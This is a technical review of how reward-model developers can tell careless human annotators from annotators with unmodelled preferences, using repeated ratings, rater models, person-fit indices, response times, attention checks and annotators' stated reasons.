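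Even accuracy on held-out choices can be misleading if the data contain a clue to the answer. LoRe's published code formatted each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks. The model learned to recognise the formatting and reached about 98% held-out accuracy, which fell to about 59% after Eldagla and colleagues corrected the error. Randomising the labels before the formatting step would have exposed the problem, because accuracy would have stayed far above 50%.

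### Predictable errors and missing information

If a richer reward model predicts an annotator's choices better, that shows the choices follow a pattern, but the pattern may be a stable bias, such as a preference for confident wrong answers. Developers who take the improvement as proof that the simpler model left out one of the annotator's values will train the AI system to sound confident. When many annotators share the bias, other people's choices will seem to confirm this mistake.

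Careless habits, such as reading only the opening lines, can be predictable too. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a harder case, in which errors cluster on ambiguous pairs. The errors then correlate with real preferences and are hard for a reward model to separate from them.

The opposite mistake is to judge a careful annotator careless because they rely on information the model never receives. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of preferences that depend on the day of the week when the data include no dates. An annotator might also check a claim online and reject a response that looks excellent. No set of weights on the response's features can capture these reasons, so a larger model may do no better.

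Giving a reward model more information about the user can help, but only if the information is relevant to the choice. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding user profiles to personalised reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject area, by up to 7.4 percentage points.

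## Repeated ratings and rater models in human-feedback data

Repeated comparisons can separate random answering from a stable preference that the reward model does not capture, but annotators in the common preference datasets rarely judge the same response twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two datasets in which the same person had rated similar material. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100.

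### Similar prompts with different scores

They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts and lower for prompts that differ in meaning. They counted a pair of prompts as similar if it scored above 0.9 in PRISM or above 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

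The PRISM figure is uncertain. The paper's robustness checks give a rate of 54.9% at the same threshold, from 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and do not explain the difference. The paper's finding that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs probably also comes from the larger set. But PRISM asks people to score competing responses to the same prompt, so many of these pairs may consist of one good response and one bad one, which an annotator can correctly score 15 points apart. The smaller set has the same problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but 70 of those had different responses.

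In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. One of the researchers judged three of the seven to be equivalent requests in different words. In the other four, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, for example because it asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 instead of teenagers. The 35.7% counted as "inconsistent" (240 of 673) includes all seven prompt pairs. In 106 of those 240 cases, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected, and in 31 the annotator rated it more than 15 points lower. The main text and the appendix define these categories differently, and only the appendix's definitions are compatible with the total of 240.

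The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Overall, 16.7% of annotators' scores on them differed by more than 30 points.

| Request | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Annotators more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

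One annotator gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. But the averages also differ by 15 points, so part of the effect was common to many annotators. The first prompt mentioned "ignoring alarms", which may sound more reckless. A reward model that takes the prompt as input could learn this shared reaction, whether or not developers want it to. On the app prompts, the averages hardly differ, so the large individual gaps mostly cancelled out. Those gaps look more like unstable opinions or inattention, though some people may have had a reason to treat a working security researcher and a student differently.

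### The 44 identical repeats

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. This left 44 pairs, with gaps of 15 to 90 points and an average gap of 35. They sorted the pairs into four categories:

- 25 were non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator had no real preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
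- 14 were constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
- 4 were measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt.
- 1 was a genuine but unsettled preference.

The researchers selected the 44 pairs for being inconsistent. The paper doesn't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so readers can't calculate how often PRISM annotators contradict themselves. There are also fewer than 44 independent cases, since the three scores for "Hello" presumably make up three of the pairs.

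Some repeated ratings may not test whether an annotator's scores are stable over time. In one pair, both copies of the reply mention investing tips that the chatbot has just given. Two separate conversations are unlikely to produce the same reply word for word, so the annotator probably scored both copies within one conversation, perhaps side by side.

The classification reflects the content more than the annotators. The researchers called an inconsistency a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible preference about the exchange. They put all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in that category, and none of the 18 pairs with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. The average gap was almost the same for non-attitudes (36.5 points) and constructed preferences (33.1), so the scores do little to support the distinction. An annotator who placed the marker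 arbitrarily to get past a greeting had no preference about the reply, but was also careless. The researchers concede that they cannot observe what people were thinking and that others might classify borderline cases differently. They argue that inattention is not the whole explanation because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but they report no figures for this.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks also miss annotators who consistently apply their own meaning of "helpful", and recommend interviews or tests for differential item functioning in these cases. For routine work, they suggest 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. By the earlier calculation, that many items would reveal a missing preference only if it were strong.

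### Inconsistency and lower harm ratings

The finding with the largest practical consequences uses another measure altogether. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 harm themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that annotator's ratings chosen at random.

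A ratio near 1 means that the theme gives no information about the ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other annotators did (t = 5.31), and across annotators the ratio correlated with the average harm rating at −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements.

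But different prompts on one theme are not repeats. Suppose every theme contains equal numbers of mild and severe requests, and one annotator gives 20 to every mild request and 90 to every severe one. Their ratings vary as much within a theme as outside it, so the ratio is about 1, as it would be for someone answering at random. Another annotator ignores severity and gives 90 to everything about children and 20 to everything about privacy, so their ratio is zero. Yet the first annotator would repeat every rating exactly if asked again, and is arguably the more careful of the two.

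This could also explain the link with permissiveness. Someone who notices that many requests on an alarming theme are harmless will rate those requests low, which raises the ratio and lowers the average. The paper's statistical model also supports this explanation. After allowing for demographic and psychological traits, about half of the remaining variation in the ratio lies between themes and only 11% between annotators. Themes with a wide mix of prompts probably make all annotators look inconsistent.

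The claim that filtering flips 18.6% of majority harm judgements also depends on this ratio. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the rating was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the half with low ratios, and for 11 when they drew only from the half with high ratios. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is 11.3%, and the two counts together are 18.7%. If the 18.6% figure adds them, more than a third of the flips (11 of 28) came from removing the consistent annotators.

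The researchers also don't compare their results with random halves. If 55 of 100 annotators call a prompt harmful, a random half of them will have a majority for "not harmful" about 12% of the time, so close votes would produce some flips by chance. The 13-point difference in average ratings is too large to be chance, and filtering on this ratio would change what a reward model learns. But the change could come from excluding people who distinguish between prompts. As the researchers acknowledge, it is still unknown whether filtering improves a reward model.

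### Reliability scores based on agreement

An older tradition estimates each annotator's reliability from how they agree with others. The standard model comes from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and gives each annotator j a confusion matrix:

C_tk = P(annotator j answers k | the true label is t).

The analyst uses the EM algorithm, as for mixture models, to jointly estimate the labels and the matrices, so annotators who seem more reliable have more influence on the estimated true labels.

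In the running example, suppose the other annotators agree that the favoured response is better in all ten pairs, and that it appears on the left in half of them. Annotator A, who flips a coin, and annotator B, who rejects long answers, each agree with this consensus five times, so both get a reliability of about 0.5. In a two-option version of the model, a vote from an annotator with reliability q changes the log-odds of the true label by log(q/(1 − q)), which is 2.2 at a reliability of 0.9 and zero at 0.5. The model therefore gives B's votes no weight, even on pairs 1 to 5, where B's judgement was perfect.

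A rater's confusion matrix can represent some biases. Someone who always clicks left has a different matrix from someone who clicks at random, even if both have the same average reliability. The matrix could also show a rater's dislike of long responses if the labels recorded whether the longer or the shorter response won. But labels usually record only the winning response's position, and developers would have to suspect a length bias before recoding them.

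*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies this model to MultiPref with three labels (first response better, tie, and second response better). An annotator's reliability score is the average of their probabilities of answering correctly for each of the three true labels. The average score was 0.646, and most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8. The scores are easy to misread because they depend on how willing an annotator is to declare a tie. An annotator who is right on every pair with a true winner but never declares a tie scores (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

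The researchers found that most of the annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, which is what chance would produce. Ignoring ties, someone who agrees with the consensus 65% of the time has a 24% chance of agreeing on two or fewer of five pairs, but almost no chance of agreeing on 40 or fewer of 100. Developers who removed the lowest scorers would mostly be removing new or occasional annotators, the ones they know least about.

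The same paper reports scores from 0.479 to 0.699 for six "annotators" in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. That dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as one annotator. Each position may combine ratings from many people, so the spread is weak evidence of how reliable any one person is.

The model also changes which disagreements are included in the training data. It labels 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple average, and the researchers drop ties before training. Models trained on the remaining pairs, with more weight on those where reliable annotators agreed, usually did better on automated benchmarks. For example, the Arena-Hard win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. These results are evidence that the method helps satisfy a general standard of quality, but they don't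 show that the people whose votes lost weight were wrong. A contested pair may reveal a minority preference.

### An attention parameter

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models carelessness more directly. With probability η, the annotator attends to a pair and picks the first response with probability p. Otherwise, the annotator picks either response with equal probability. A company that wants to know η can compare the annotator's labels with an expert's or with the annotator's own repeat labels of the same pairs.

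If the expert would pick the first response with probability p_e, the chance that the two agree, averaged over pairs, is

(1 + c̄η)/2, where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½).

If the annotator and the expert would each pick the favoured response 80% of the time, c̄ is 0.36, and even a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert only 68% of the time. An annotator who attends to four pairs in five agrees 64% of the time. Because this difference is small, the expert has to check many labels to detect it. Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator on three of four preference datasets.

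The method fails for annotator B no matter how many labels the expert checks. B's preferences match the expert's on pairs 1 to 5 and oppose them on pairs 6 to 10, so the terms cancel and c̄ is zero. B therefore agrees with the expert half the time at any level of attention. A company that assumed the usual c̄ of 0.36 would conclude that B never pays attention.

Their alternative is to show some pairs twice. The chance that an annotator gives the same label both times is

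½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ allows for an attentive person changing their mind. The expert's taste has disappeared from the formula, and so has the population's. B repeats every answer and passes, while A repeats half and fails. Repeats are also more informative per pair. With δ at 0.1 and c̄ at 0.36, a company would need at least six times as many expert-checked labels as repeated pairs to estimate η equally well.

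But the method identifies only the product η(1 − δ). If an annotator repeats 80% of their answers, the product is 0.6. They may have attended to 60% of the pairs and had firm views on all of those, or attended to every pair and had unsettled views on many. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small for attentive people, but the findings on constructed preferences give some reason to doubt this for value-laden questions. The formula also assumes that an annotator attends to a pair either both times it is shown or neither time. If attention instead varies independently between showings, the annotator attends both times with probability η², so η² should replace η in the formula. An annotator who attends 80% of the time would then appear to attend only 64% of the time.

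A competent annotator who disagrees with others scores as unreliable when compared with a consensus or an expert, but as reliable when compared with their own earlier answers. An annotator with a stable bias scores as just as reliable on that second comparison.

### Shrinking individual estimates towards the average

The trouble with annotators who have few labels has a standard statistical remedy. *PEBS* applies it to people who give numerical scores. It models a person's score as αr + β, where r is the reward model's output, the offset β captures generosity, and the slope α captures how strongly the person's scores follow the reward. (This β is not the inverse temperature, whose role α plays here.) The method then moves each person's slope towards the population's:

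shrunk slope = ω × own slope + (1 − ω) × population slope, with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

τ² is the variance of true slopes between people, and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate, which falls as they rate more responses. Suppose the population slope is 4, τ² is 4, and one rater's own data give a slope of 0. If V is 12, ω is 0.25 and the shrunk slope is 3. With ten times as many ratings, V is 1.2 and the shrunk slope is 0.9. The rater is treated as ordinary until the evidence says otherwise, which protects newcomers from a bad start. It also makes a newcomer with unusual tastes look ordinary.

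On the scores of 1,394 PRISM participants, shrinkage cut the prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6%). Fitting each person separately without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7 points. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which account for differences in how generously people use the scale. That part of the gain appeared even when the researcher shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information.

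The *PEBS* correction doesn't help predict annotators' choices. It is a straight line with a positive slope, which never changes the order of two responses, so accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without it. *PEBS* therefore can't represent an annotator who ranks responses differently from the reward model. Given enough ratings, B would get a slope near zero, as a careless annotator would.

### Severity and misfit in many-facet Rasch models

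Examiners who grade essays also differ in generosity, and psychometricians have a model that separates it from erratic marking. The many-facet Rasch model adds a term for each source of variation. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use it for ratings of machine-written news summaries:

log [P(score k + 1) / P(score k)] = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the dimension − threshold for step k.

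Raters score each summary on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. A rater who gives everything a point less than other raters do has high severity but fits the model well, because their scores are as predictable as anyone's. A rater who scores at random fits badly, and so does a careful rater who marks down long summaries, because the model has no term for length.

An annotator's severity affects ratings but not pairwise comparisons. It shifts their judgment of both responses by the same amount, so a harsh annotator and a generous one make the same choices. Severity therefore can't explain why an annotator's pairwise choices disagree with a reward model.

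Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to eight human raters (three experts and five crowd workers) and to 17 language models, all rating 1,600 summaries on the four dimensions. For each summary and dimension, they calculated residuals, which measure how far the ratings fell from the fitted model's expectation. Humans and language models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all about where the large residuals were (0.15). Language models had large residuals more often on consistency with the source, and humans more often on coherence.

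They also calculated infit and outfit for every rater, and their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis without raters whose values fell outside the range 0.5 to 1.5. They used this person-fit screen on people who judge AI output to check that badly fitting raters had not produced the main result, and did not investigate why those raters fitted badly. They say that large residuals may reflect disagreement, a wrong model or structure the model leaves out.

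Dropping the crowd workers and comparing the experts with the larger language models raised the rank correlation for quality from 0.41 to 0.69. The crowd workers may have been careless, or they may have wanted something different from a summary, and the correlation is compatible with both explanations.

Adding interaction terms to a rater model can help explain part of the misfit. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared nine language models with the human raters of a hate speech dataset, who had answered ten questions about each social media comment. All nine models were less severe than the median human, meaning that they called comments hateful more readily. Sachdeva and Boudol then let each model's severity vary by question, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The models were especially likely to apply the overall label "hate speech", but generally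 less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. The largest disagreements suggest that the models took the severe questions more literally than people did.

Repeated ratings miss this kind of difference, where a rater consistently reads a question in another way. The interaction terms can find it because the dataset records which question each answer belongs to. The dataset also records the group each comment targeted, so the researchers could also test whether severity depended on that. A preference tied to something unrecorded would stay in the residuals. Cong and colleagues similarly let each rater's severity vary by dimension, and the large residuals for humans and language models still occurred in different places.

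Sachdeva and Boudol also state the Rasch school's principle that poor fit is information about the items, the raters or the construct, and that analysts shouldn't adjust the model to remove it. A Rasch analyst who found annotator B would ask whether the task was measuring one thing, whereas most reward-model developers would drop B or add parameters.

Language models that grade essays can be consistent with themselves yet disagree with each other. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models differed in severity by up to 219 points, although their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Each model needed only one or two scores per essay to reproduce its own results well. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but did not make them accurate. High self-agreement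 in a human annotator is likewise not enough to show that the ratings are accurate.

### Person-fit indices and reward-model annotators

No published study appears to have applied lz, lz* or a similar index to the annotators of reward-model data to tell careless people from people the model misrepresents. Such a study could exist under another name, such as rater fit or annotator quality. The infit and outfit screen by Cong and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only eight people rating summaries and does not try to separate the two explanations. Sunkavalli also cites work by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) that uses the many-facet Rasch model to correct human labels in AI pipelines, but that work corrects for severity rather than diagnosing misfit.

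The calculation would not be hard, as long as developers left each annotator's own labels out of training and used one β for everyone. MultiPref's 10,461 pairs, for example, provide about 184 labels per annotator on average. But the result would only be a list of annotators who fit badly, and it would not show which of them had been careless.

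## Response times, attention checks and annotators' explanations

Once developers have a list of annotators whose choices fit the reward model badly, they can check how long each annotator spent on comparisons, how they answered planted questions and what reasons they gave for their choices. This evidence can be informative even if the reward model is wrong. For example, someone who chooses between two long responses in three seconds can't have read them.

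Most of the evidence comes from surveys and tests. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, although recording them would take little extra software. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes response times as essentially free to collect.

### How response times inform a mixture model

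The simplest rule counts every answer faster than a cutoff as careless. Rettig and Blom (2024) agree that very fast answers are a good sign of inattention, but note that researchers have struggled to find a cutoff that works in practice. A mixture model avoids the cutoff by letting the response times of careless and attentive answers overlap.

*Accounting for careless and insufficient effort responding in large-scale survey data* reviews such a model, which Ulitzsch and several colleagues developed for questionnaires. Like mixture models based on answers alone, it has an attentive class and a careless one, but each class also predicts how long an answer takes. For an attentive answer that takes t seconds,

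ln t = item's usual log time − person's speed − γ × distance + random variation.

The distance is how far the person's trait lies from the middle of the item's scale. A positive γ means people answer faster when a statement clearly does or doesn't describe them. Response times for careless answers follow a single distribution, with a lower average, for all people and items. The model also estimates how often careless people choose each option, without assuming they click at random or tick the same box throughout.

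Bayes' rule can combine an annotator's answer and response time to give the probability that a choice was careless. Suppose 10% of annotators' choices are careless. Careless choices typically take 5 seconds and attentive ones 40, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log time for both. The probability of carelessness is then 75% for a choice made in 8 seconds and 7% for one made in 15. But if the annotator also rejected a response that attentive people accept 95% of the time, the probability that the 15-second choice was careless rises to 44%.

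That last step makes the result depend on the reward model again. Annotator B, who rejects long responses, could look more careless with every rejection, even when reading at a normal speed. To get evidence that doesn't depend on the reward model, developers can calculate the probability from response times alone before adding the choices.

Ulitzsch's group applied the model to the answers of 2,847 German students in PISA 2015, an international study of 15-year-olds. Seven items covered environmental awareness and five covered enjoyment of science. The estimated careless share was about 8% on the first screen and 4% on the second. Careless answers typically took 2.1 seconds, close to the median of 2.5 seconds for all answers, so no time cutoff could have cleanly separated careless from attentive answers. Students who knew more about the environment or enjoyed science more were slightly more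 attentive, so removing the careless ones would have overrepresented these students in the sample. The estimated careless share roughly doubled with one of the coarser measures of time.

Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2024), in *Using response times for joint modeling of careless responding*, extended the approach to attentive people who habitually choose the ends of the scale. They found that ignoring either carelessness or this habit can change conclusions about students' attitudes. The extended model is closer to what developers need because it separates a stable habit from carelessness, but the analyst has to specify the habit in advance.

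### Screen times in PISA 2018

The full model takes too much computation for very large surveys. *Accounting for careless and insufficient effort responding in large-scale survey data* therefore proposes a method that uses only the time each student spent on a screen. The analyst fits a mixture of bell curves to the logarithms of these times and labels the curve with the lowest average as careless. If a student's time on a screen has a 70% probability of belonging to that curve, their answers on that screen get a weight of 0.3. The weights don't depend on the answers, so a wrong model of the answers can't distort the weights.

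The researchers applied the method to 403,117 students and 48 scales from the PISA 2018 questionnaire. The careless share averaged about 6%, ranging from 3% to 17% across scales. For a typical scale, the expected share rose from 3% near the start of the questionnaire to 10% at the end, and it was higher for longer items. Students with a high probability of carelessness also skipped more questions (average correlation 0.67). These patterns are what one would expect if the method had found careless students. By comparison, a cutoff of two seconds per item would have classified 53% of cases as careless, and a cutoff of one second only 3%.

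The method's main weakness is that it nearly always finds a careless group. It fitted more than one curve to the response times in all but 0.15% of cases, and it automatically labels the group with the lowest average time careless. Among Italian-speaking students in Italy, the response times on one scale had unusually long tails, which the method fitted with a narrow curve and a wide one. The two averages were almost equal, but the narrow curve's was slightly lower, so the method labelled 90% of the students careless. The researchers presume that this label is false and recommend inspecting such cases by eye.

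Weighting changed most conclusions very little. On a typical scale, the median change in a group's average was 0.01 standard deviations, and on the scale with the most carelessness it was 0.17. One reason is that careless students often skipped questions, so they contributed few answers. Annotators who have to pick a response before they can move on can't skip questions, so carelessness may distort preference data more.

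### Faked and edited answers

Response times also differ when people deliberately distort their answers. In *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026) analysed the personality tests of 1,824 applicants for police training in Germany. Their model classes each answer as honest, edited (an honest answer adjusted to look better) or purely faked. It classed about half of the answers as honest, a quarter as edited and a quarter as faked. The median time was 5.9 seconds for honest answers, 6.5 for edited ones and 4.7 for faked ones.

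The model assumes that editing takes longer than answering honestly, so the applicants' data can't confirm that it does. A preliminary experiment, in which 72 people answered the same items under three instructions, provides better evidence. The median response time was 3.9 seconds when they answered honestly, 4.3 when they embellished honest answers and 3.7 when they ignored their real personality.

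Distortion that takes extra thought slows people down, whereas carelessness usually speeds them up. An annotator who forms an opinion and then adjusts it to suit the guidelines should be slower than usual. One who immediately picks the answer the guidelines seem to favour may be slightly faster, and so harder to tell from a careless annotator. These differences are small compared with the variation within each class, so a single response time is weak evidence of an answer's class. In simulations, the model classified 63.3% of answers correctly with response times and 58.5% without them.

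### Fast experts, slow confusion and AI help

An attentive choice can be fast because it is easy. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* describes choosing as a drift-diffusion process, in which evidence for one response builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a limit and the person chooses. The evidence builds up faster when the reward gap is wider. With the limits used in the paper, the probability of choosing a response works out as σ(gap), as in Bradley–Terry, and the average decision time is

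tanh(gap/2) / (2 × gap),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. A decision with a gap of 3 takes 60% as long as one between equally good responses.

How long an annotator takes should depend on how strongly that annotator prefers one response over the other. B strongly prefers the shorter response in pairs 6 to 10, so B may decide quickly without being careless. A careful annotator with no preference should take longest, so response times could distinguish them from someone who flips a coin and clicks at once, even though their choices look the same.

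When responses are long, annotators spend most of their time reading. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word responses take two and a half minutes. An annotator who chooses after 20 seconds hasn't read both in full, but an expert may have had good reason to stop early, such as spotting a fatal error in the first line of code.

Slow answers are ambiguous too. An annotator who takes ten minutes may be checking a claim, struggling with the instructions or watching a video. In the PISA 2015 analysis, the estimation failed until the researchers removed 29 response times longer than 90 seconds.

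AI tools make response times even less informative. An annotator can paste both responses into a chatbot, wait a plausible amount of time and copy its choice. If the chatbot's choices are consistent and close to the reward model's, person-fit indices would not detect this either.

### Attention checks and questions with agreed answers

Attention checks are planted questions with one acceptable answer. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of the 139 articles in a leading psychology journal in 2019 used such checks to exclude people.

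Attentive people sometimes fail attention checks. Curran and Hauser (2019) asked people to think aloud while answering attention-check items such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Some gave valid reasons for a supposedly wrong answer, and how often this happened varied widely between items. The survey firm Morning Consult tested a check that told people to select one option from a list, then told them to ignore that instruction and select two specific options. More than half failed, and many of those who failed had selected one of the two specified options.

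Annotators are more likely to fail an attention check by accident when there are several. In *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, between 37% and 48% of participants missed at least one of six checks, and warnings about careless answering made no significant difference. If careful people had a 10% chance of missing each check, 47% of them would miss at least one of six (1 − 0.9⁶), so developers shouldn't reject an annotator for a single failure.

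Many inattentive people pass attention checks. Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, cite research from 2020 in which 84% of bogus respondents passed traditional checks. They also examined a large US political survey after the polling firm had removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions or wrote nonsense. On each of two topics, 4–6% of the remaining respondents supported two opposite policies, such as both increasing and reducing the number of police. About 2% did so on both topics. Someone answering at random would support both policies on a topic only a quarter of the time, so the share of inattentive people is probably higher than these figures.

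Careless people can also make up a large part of a small group. Of the 839 respondents who said they were transgender, 29% contradicted themselves at least once, about three times the overall rate. Blatte and Schaffner suspect some people ticked that box by mistake. Developers who add a class for a rare preference may similarly find careless annotators in it.

Passing an attention check shows only that the annotator read one short instruction, and the same person may skim two long responses that take minutes to compare. Pairs with an agreed answer, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a sum, are closer to the real task, but an inattentive annotator can still pass. Suppose developers plant ten of these pairs and require at least eight correct answers. Someone who guesses on every pair passes about 5% of the time. Someone who guesses on one pair in five and gets 95% of the others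 right passes about 85% of the time, and would probably be less accurate on harder comparisons.

The agreed answers also need to be based on facts. If experts chose them by taste and usually preferred the longer response, B would fail the checks for the same reason that B fits the reward model badly.

A few attention checks probably do little harm. In two studies with 816 people, *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?* (Kung, Kwok and Brown, 2018) found no evidence that checks distorted answers to a management questionnaire. But Vogelsmeier and colleagues warn that frequent checks may confuse attentive people, which makes checks unsuitable for tracking attention from moment to moment.

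### Flagging an answer before explaining it

Psychologists disagree about what an unexpected answer means. Much of the research on detection treats it as a threat to the data and looks for the cause in the respondent. Maddox and Zumbo (2026), in *Re-interpreting aberrant responses in educational and psychological assessments*, prefer an older approach from Lee Cronbach. In 1946 Cronbach described "response sets", tendencies such as guessing or agreeing that make people answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. He wanted to remove the test features that bring out these tendencies, rather than the respondents. Berg took the opposite view in 1957, arguing that deviant answers reveal abnormal people and that item content isn't important.

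Maddox and Zumbo propose that analysts first flag unexpected answers without assuming a cause, then investigate them, treating the test's content, design and administration as possible causes. They point out that people may answer fast because they are experts, are tired or have sensibly judged an item too hard. Disabilities can affect reading, concentration and control of a mouse, so a rule based on response times may penalise people who are making an effort.

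They don't estimate how common these innocent explanations are. They also question whether careless answering is a distinct phenomenon, but that view is hard to reconcile with the PISA 2018 results. Students the method labelled careless skipped more questions and tended to get the same label on later screens, which expertise wouldn't explain. The same results also support examining the test itself, because carelessness increased with item length and towards the end of the questionnaire. Developers who see annotators speeding up late in a session could try shorter sessions before replacing anyone.

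For reward models, Cronbach's definition suggests an experiment for the second step. Developers could shorten the long response in a pair without changing its substance and show the pair to B again. If B now accepts the shortened response, length was probably why B rejected the original.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Annotators' reasons can reveal a feature nobody thought to measure, or a fault in the task. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* reports a study in which people thought aloud while completing standard psychological questionnaires and then discussed them in interviews. Participants had trouble interpreting and answering the items, and felt the format missed nuance. If several annotators misread the same instruction, developers should rewrite it.

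Reasons that people give afterwards are less reliable. In an experiment by Blatte and Schaffner, 546 people who had just supported both raising and cutting police spending saw their two answers and had to say whether they had meant them, and 53% said yes. Some may have been defending a mistake, and others may not have read the new question either. Being asked didn't make people more careful. On abortion, 33% contradicted themselves again, compared with 35% of those who hadn't been asked.

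A careless annotator who has to explain a choice afterward can read the responses for the first time and find a good reason, or ask a chatbot for one. Careful annotators may also invent reasons, especially if they had no settled preference when they chose. Having annotators think aloud during the comparison avoids some of this problem, but it takes longer and may make them more careful than they normally are.

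Developers can test an annotator's stated reason on new choices. If B says that the rejected responses were too long, developers can predict that B will choose the shorter response in each of ten new pairs. An annotator who gave the same reason but chose at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten predictions. Because B has named the feature, developers also don't need to search through many features, some of which might match B's choices by chance.

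Response times can help show whether B values brevity or is just tired of reading. If B spends more time on longer responses before rejecting them, B has probably read them. If B rejects them within seconds, impatience is more likely.
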